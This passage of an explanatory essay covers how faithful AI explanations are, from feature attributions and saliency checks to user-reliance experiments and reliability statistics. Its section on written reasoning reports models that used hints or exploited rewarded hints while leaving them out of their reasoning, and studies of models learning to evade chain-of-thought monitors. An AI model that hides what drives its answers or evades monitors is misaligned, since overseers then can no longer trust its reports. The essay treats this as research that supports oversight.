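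Suppose the inputs stand for fever and low blood pressure, and a doctor wants to know how the score will change once the fever comes down. From "fever: 0.5" she might expect the score to fall by half. That is right for model B, but model A's score drops to zero, which she could not tell from the explanation.

The explanations also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input has the same value in the baseline as in the case being explained, so it gets no credit in either model. The second input gets 1 in model A and 0.5 in model B, so the two explanations differ. LIME can also give both models the same slopes. If it weights all four input combinations equally, it fits a slope of 0.5 to each input in both models. The fit is perfect for model B but off by 0.25 on each of the four outputs for model A. A user who sees the error as well as the slopes can tell that the explanation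 of model A is missing something.

### Scrambling the model

Anyone can check an explanation of a model with two inputs against the whole model, but nobody knows the right explanation for a large network, so researchers have looked for signs that an explanation must be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the best-known tests. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. Adebayo and colleagues argued that if a map describes what the network learned, destroying what the network learned should change the map.

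They did this with two tests. In the first, they replaced the learned weights of trained image networks, including Inception v3, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones.

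Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM. Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, lost all correlation with those in the original map almost at once.

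Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. An outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a person judging by eye would probably accept it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results also depend on the images. The paper used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. It passed this modified test, as did the plain gradient. When an image contains a single object, a good map and a mere outline of the object may look the same, so the original test was probably too harsh on some methods.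 Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods with one another in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

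The researchers defined measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. They then applied six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets.

One test used a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature, and rank agreement on the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which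 score whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. The plain gradient concerns small changes to an input, whereas Integrated Gradients concerns the whole difference between an input and a baseline. Methods of similar design tended to agree, which fits this explanation. But users seldom choose a method to suit their question. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

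### A proof that attributions can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a far more general version of the two-model example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the same contribution it would get on its own.

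A person might use a feature's contribution to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the case, for instance whether raising that feature raises or lowers the output. Her accuracy can be measured separately for models that behave the first way and models that behave the second, taking the worst case for each. By the theorem, these two rates cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case the contribution helps her no more than guessing would.

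In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the case and any feature contribution, and construct a model that has both. They do this by changing the model's behaviour farther from the case, where it affects the contribution through the baseline but is outside what the person is asking about. Most neural networks are flexible enough for this, but linear models are not.

A worst case might never arise in practice, so they also looked at averages. In a family of very simple curves, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and moved single features up and down by 10% of their range to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction of the change about as well as guessing. The plain gradient and LIME could do better on simple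 tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant feature changed. In the two-model example, one extra run, at (1, 0), is enough. Despite the theorem, a Shapley value is still a correct answer to how to share out the credit, but people often want to know something else. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results. Under the theorem, that inference is not justified.

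### Rankings that change with retraining

The tests up to 2022 mostly held the model fixed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested whether SHAP's ranking of features changes when developers retrain a model on the same data with a different random seed. The ranking was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Correlation between features can skew how an explanation divides credit among them. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information about a borrower. A model built from decision trees can use either, and which one it uses first is partly chance. The first gets most of the credit because the other has little left to add. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two features' credit in an idealised model of this kind, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, the first feature gets about 2.8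 times as much credit as an equally informative second feature.

They proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Two equally good models can differ on which feature in a pair matters more. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to flip between them, and one that stays the same has to be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to call the pair a tie. Caraker and colleagues do this by averaging SHAP values over many models, and with 25 or more they got the share of flips below 1%. But the average describes all the models together, and a bank or hospital normally runs just one.

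The older tests did not show that even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe an accident of training. Epic's tree-based sepsis program is vulnerable to this because vital signs are often correlated. After a refit, the top reason listed for a patient could change even if the program predicted sepsis just as well as before. Staff who watched the explanations for signs of trouble would then get a false alarm.

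### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a message presenting the answer as information from unauthorised access to a computer system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and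 the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged this. On average, Claude's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

In another experiment, they trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

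A model could use these hints by copying the answer, without working anything out, so it had no need to mention them in its written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) repeated this type of experiment with harder versions, in which the model had to reason at length to use the information. The written reasoning then revealed what the model was doing. Models could learn to hide it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Written reasoning therefore seems most faithful when the model needs to write it out to reach the answer.

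More capable models may have less need to write out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement of plans from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, fewer tasks will require a model to write out reasoning that reveals its computation.

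### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the model's computation directly. They try to break a network into parts that people can understand and work out how those parts interact. If they succeed, their explanation will be faithful because it describes the computation itself rather than imitating the model from outside.

Neurons, the network's basic units, are the obvious parts to start with, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network reacted both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In 2023 researchers began training second networks to find these combinations, which they called features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability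 Techniques* (2026), a lay account, describes how the early success faded. Different teams' sets of features for the same model did not match. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The need for interpretability has also grown, partly because models'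 written reasoning reveals less than it did and investigators have had to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents.

One tool that Anthropic's researchers consider promising translates a network's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study. The model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. The first copy turns this list into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out important information should lower their reward.

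The method thus comes with an indirect test that LIME and SHAP lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. For instance, the second copy might rebuild the numbers from a description's general topic even if its details are false. The descriptions still became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried, as measured against known facts such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings by independent methods.

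Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools of this kind, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even an accurate description from such a tool covers the model's state at only one moment. It can show that the model has detected that it is being tested, but not how that information affects the answer.

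Some researchers still hope to explain models fully. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. He blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for the results from the old image network that did most to persuade the field. With design improvements that later became standard, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, up from almost none. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron, have one main function.

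Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), collected researchers' reactions and concluded that the work is important but in some ways overstated, partly because the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figures that people set beside it. Knowing what most neurons respond to is also not the same as knowing how billions of connections combine those responses into one answer. If Cammarata is right, though, researchers could study how they combine on the network itself, without first building an approximate map whose faithfulness is also in doubt.

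### The case for partly faithful explanations

Defenders of current methods can accept most of these results and still find the methods useful. All explanations simplify, including those engineers and doctors give each other, and an incomplete one may still contain what a person needs. Ribeiro and colleagues add that LIME can measure how well its simple model fits and show the user the result, which would expose model A in the example above. Schuster and Boge hold that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. A researcher debugging a model needs a more faithful explanation, while a user deciding whether to accept one prediction is generally better off with a simpler one.

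An imperfect explanation can still be useful to people who can check what it suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that was 94% accurate at telling messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. They used LIME, an explanation method, to trace one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Anyone who doubts this can delete the word and run the classifier again, so the explanation only has to be good enough to suggest the experiment. Investigators can also follow up on a chain of thought that mentions a hint, or a translated internal state that mentions a test.

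It is less convincing when an explanation contains nothing suspicious. In the hint experiments, models that had used a hint usually left it out of their reasoning, so a clean account was poor evidence of a clean process. Schuster and Boge's advice also seems risky for the ordinary user. She has the least opportunity to check an explanation, and a simple account that is wrong may mislead her more than a complicated one she ignores. (Whether explanations in fact improve people's decisions is a question for experiments with users.)

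For the patient whose sepsis score stayed low, staff could run the program again with a faster heart rate or a higher lactate, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If the score hardly changes, the program would probably have missed her even if she had been visibly deteriorating. This is more useful than a list of each input's contribution to the score, although it covers only the changes that staff try.

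## Do explanations help people know when to rely on an AI system?

A doctor on a night shift rarely has time to rerun a sepsis program with altered measurements. She usually sees a score, perhaps with a short explanation, and decides whether to act on it. The explanation is useful if it makes her more likely to act on accurate scores and discount inaccurate ones. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this with students, paid online participants and hospital clinicians, mostly on tasks much simpler than diagnosing sepsis.

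### Explainability and reported trust

Many studies have measured how people's reported trust in a system relates to how explainable it is. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 such studies and found a weak correlation of 0.19 to 0.20, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

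Even a much stronger correlation would not show that the trust was deserved. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people played a loan-approval game with the help of two models. One model was about 90% accurate, and the other was about 65% accurate because Sunny had randomised 40% of the answers it learned from. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 among people who saw no explanation and 4.22 among those who could question the system interactively. With so few people the exact figures mean little, but Sunny also noticed that participants accepted the bad model more readily when they could interpret its reasoning, which would look like a success if trust were the only measure.

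An explanation that worked well would raise trust in an accurate model and lower it in an inaccurate one. Across both models, the correlation between explanation and trust could then be zero. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from Rudin and colleagues, who say that interpretable models may also cause distrust, and that they are valuable because they let users work out whether trust or distrust is right.

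### Measuring reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong, and a record of what people decided. Let a be the system's accuracy, p the rate at which people follow it when it is right, and q the rate at which they overrule it when it is wrong. If there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of people's decisions is

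accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q

Researchers have to report how often people accept correct recommendations (p) separately from how often they reject incorrect ones (q), because people's accuracy can rise without any improvement in their judgement. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time and explanations make people ten percentage points more likely to agree with any recommendation. Then p rises by ten points, q falls by ten, and accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. If the system later became wrong more often than right, the same increase in agreement would make people's decisions worse.

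A study should also compare people who see an explained recommendation with people who see the recommendation alone, since otherwise it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that people in earlier studies that reported benefits could have improved just by agreeing with the AI system more often. In one of those studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, but the system was right 87% of the time by itself.

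Some experiments ask people to answer before they see any advice, which separates those who changed their minds from those who would have agreed anyway. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did this with teams answering quiz-style questions. Teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

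### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiment so that people would not become more accurate by blindly agreeing with the AI system. They recruited 1,626 online workers and chose examples on which the system was about as accurate as people. Some workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the system's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

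On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the system alone was 84% accurate. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the system's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words that LIME highlighted. Overall, on all three tasks, people and the system did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not improve accuracy further. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people less accurate when the system was wrong. Highlights chosen by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either, so the quality of LIME's highlights was not the only problem.

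A more recent experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, reports both rates. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
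|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the accuracy of people's decisions by about three percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. People followed more of the model's correct advice, which added about 3.5 points, but overruled less of its wrong advice, which subtracted about 0.6. The drop in overruling was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that people had become better at spotting errors. In every group, people were right between 62% and 67% of the time, which was less often than the model, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

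Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. People followed the overall advice more often when these two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* similarly found that when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct first guess more than 10% of the time.

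Other studies have mostly found similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when given a neutral written explanation, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further benefit. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

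These sessions were short (the median participant in the car experiment finished in 17 minutes), so they don't show whether people who use a system for months learn which of its recommendations to doubt.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

According to Raees and Papangelis, most experiments on reliance recruit online workers. These workers may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad explanation, and experts might do better. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who can tell that a program has relied on the wrong parts of an image.

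In a 2023 study described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the X-rays and records of patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They also saw a model's ratings, and about half of them saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had most influenced the model.

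Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high pneumonia rating to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs. Anyone looking for a fault in the model could have found it in the heatmaps.

Clinicians working alone were 73% accurate. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with heatmaps recovering as much as seven points, but even then the clinicians would have been less accurate than they were alone.

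Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to tell them. The clinicians in the study were also trying to diagnose a patient rather than audit a model, and may have only glanced at the heatmap. This weakens the argument that explanations expose right answers given for the wrong reasons. Caruana's group found the asthma problem while studying their model before anyone used it, which is very different from using one on a ward.

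Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

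### Explanations compared with stated probabilities

If explanations mainly make people agree with the system more, telling them how likely its answer is to be right might be better. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two approaches with university students, who earned money for each correct answer.

The first experiment used visual puzzles in which a person picks the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. For each puzzle, 27 students gave an answer, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their own answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the system's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale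 without making them more accurate.

The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four saw the system's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the system's probability for each option. Every student did ten hard puzzles, and the system was wrong on four of them. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of the system's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. It was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities.

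These percentages are not enough to conclude that explanations hide errors and probabilities reveal them. The version of the paper revised in August 2026 reports that the differences in recovery across the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055, just above the usual cut-off of .05). If the type of help made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear about one time in eighteen. Each group had only 80 chances to correct an error, so the two percentages represent 13 and 30 recoveries. The revised paper concludes that the system's answer accounted for the main benefit, raising accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of the additions significantly improved on the answer alone. These results don't show that the formats are equally good, and a larger experiment might find a real difference.

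The comparison has two other weaknesses. The students who read explanations got answers from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those who saw probabilities got theirs from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, so the two groups may have faced different kinds of error. Recovery also required solving the puzzle, so a student who rightly distrusted the system but then picked another wrong option counted as a failure. Students working alone solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

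### When people can check the reasoning

In a third experiment, explanations clearly helped. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT logic questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The system was again wrong on four of the ten.

| What students saw | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
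| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the system's score of 60%. Blind agreement can't produce that pattern, but these students still missed more than half of the errors.

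The evidence for higher accuracy is stronger than the evidence for better recovery. The paper gives the same test statistic (H = 22.30) for both, probably because one was copied by mistake. The recovery rates are also fairly uncertain because each group had only 80 chances to correct an error.

A logic question contains nearly everything a reader needs to check an explanation's claim that one statement follows from another. Explanations of the visual puzzles were harder to check because students had to translate a verbal description back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the different results, but they cannot isolate its effect because the model and the quality of its explanations also changed. The probabilities were also less useful for the visual puzzles because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

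The type of task cannot be the whole reason. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no significant benefit from them on LSAT questions. Here too they did far less for accuracy than ChatGPT-5's explanations, so something about the newer explanations evidently made them more useful.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help because they do not let people verify whether an answer is correct. This fits most of the experiments. The highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the system, but the reader still has to judge the review. Book reviews were a partial exception in Bansal and colleagues' study. When the system was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the system's confidence. Most people could classify those reviews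 correctly without help, so they were well placed to notice the system's mistake.

Source material can help people check an AI system's answers better than an explanation does. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several aids for verifying AI-generated answers and found that people who read a language model's explanation were worse at detecting errors than people who read passages retrieved from the source. According to the paper, a passage saves people the work of finding evidence but leaves them to judge the answer, while an explanation does part of the judging for them and lets their attention drift. When answers were harder to validate, participants relied on the system more if they had the explanation, but they did not report trusting the explanation more than the other aids, so a questionnaire about that trust would not have detected the effect.

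People who cannot check an explanation have to judge it by how convincing it seems, which can mislead them. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the features people trusted in explanations differed from those that predicted a correct answer. If an explanation of a sepsis score lists the patient's measurements, a doctor can confirm them at the bedside, but not that they justify the score.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

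Most proposals for explaining AI systems have apparently never been tested this way. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

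The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. The researchers would have counted a paper as untested if it tested its method on people but used none of their search terms in its title or abstract, and they did not read a sample of the other 18,001 papers to check how often this happened. They note that even if they had missed nine out of ten such tests, the share would still be only 7%. An earlier survey they cite also suggests a higher share. It found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated explanations with users, though it covered a more selective group of papers.

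Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students to evaluate tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one, or just asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Participants can say yes and still be no better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

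## What evidence could establish that a system is reliable?

Experiments with users show how well people work with a system over an hour or less. Hospital managers who want to know how often a sepsis program will be wrong over the next five years need a record of the program at work and a sound way to predict future errors from it. Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mainly for nuclear power stations and aircraft, and more recently for self-driving cars.

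### A run of trials without a failure

The simplest record is a run of n trials in which the system never failed. Suppose each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p, so that the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long clean run very unlikely, so seeing one is a reason to reject high values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

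(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Supporting a claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises that to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

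The resulting "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If a regulator tested a hundred systems that were all slightly too unreliable, about five would pass. The figure is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the system is good enough.

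*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to support the claim that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

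| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for some failures and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Its figures are much larger because the test has to distinguish two similar rates, and the miles required grow roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Showing that the cars' fatality rate is 5% lower than that of human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

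Developers can collect evidence about crashes much faster than evidence about deaths, but a low crash rate does not establish a low death rate. A self-driving car could have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still have more fatal ones. The death rate for human drivers, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before putting them on sale. Companies now run far more than a hundred cars and have long road records, which shortens the wait but does not change the number of miles needed.

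### How long a clean record will last

The 3/n bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a hospital or an airline may prefer to know the chance of getting through a future period without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated this chance in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing.

They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing else might start by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, multiplies this flat starting belief by the chance of the clean record, e^(−λt₀), and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The observer's belief about λ then has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance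 of t further clean hours over that belief gives

R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. The same belief gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀, so in this case the Bayesian answer matches the 3/n bound.

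Epic's sepsis program ran for 24 weeks at Mass General Brigham without a decline. If a failure means a lasting decline, the formula gives the program a 24/(24 + 260) chance, or about 8%, of running five more years (260 weeks) without one. That is a fair measure of how little 24 good weeks establish by themselves. A hospital would normally have other grounds for judging the program, and Littlewood and Strigini call the formula's flat starting belief rather unrealistic.

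### Very high reliability and prior belief

Aviation rules for civil airliners commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But an observer with no prior belief about a system would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to conclude that it had a 50% chance of running for another billion.

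Someone who already has reason to expect high reliability can reach the same conclusion sooner. Littlewood and Strigini described the prior belief with two numbers, a and b, which change the formula to

R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

They then asked what an observer must have believed beforehand to give a program a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. One solution is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Setting t₀ to zero gives this observer's initial estimate, a 45.8% chance that the program would last a million hours, which the test raised to 50%. Another solution, with a = 0.5, starts at 49.9%. In both cases, almost all of the final confidence preceded the test. A smaller b allows a lower initial estimate, such as 25% when b = 1, but even 25% is a lot of confidence in an untested program.

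Finding and fixing faults also has limits. When one command-and-control system was tested, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

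A strong prior belief therefore has to come from a source other than tests of the finished product. One possible source is the developer's track record. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and nobody knew anything about its reliability before those projects, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one fails is 1 in 12, which is far too high for an airliner. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity.

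Redundancy helps less when systems tend to fail on the same inputs. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. In experiments, separately written programs gave a much smaller gain, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the other. Neural networks trained on similar data probably have the same weakness.

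Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence gave somewhat more confidence, but not enough for the highest targets. They favoured designing the surrounding system to depend less on the software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, for example, did not allow anyone to claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, however good it seemed, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

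Zhao and colleagues make a related proposal for self-driving cars. A simple safety subsystem, whose only task might be to bring the car to a safe stop, need not contain any learned parts. Engineers can then verify it by conventional methods, and their confidence in it can support a prior belief about the whole car. (Explanations are another possible source of prior belief, though turning one into a probability is harder.)

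### Conservative Bayesian inference

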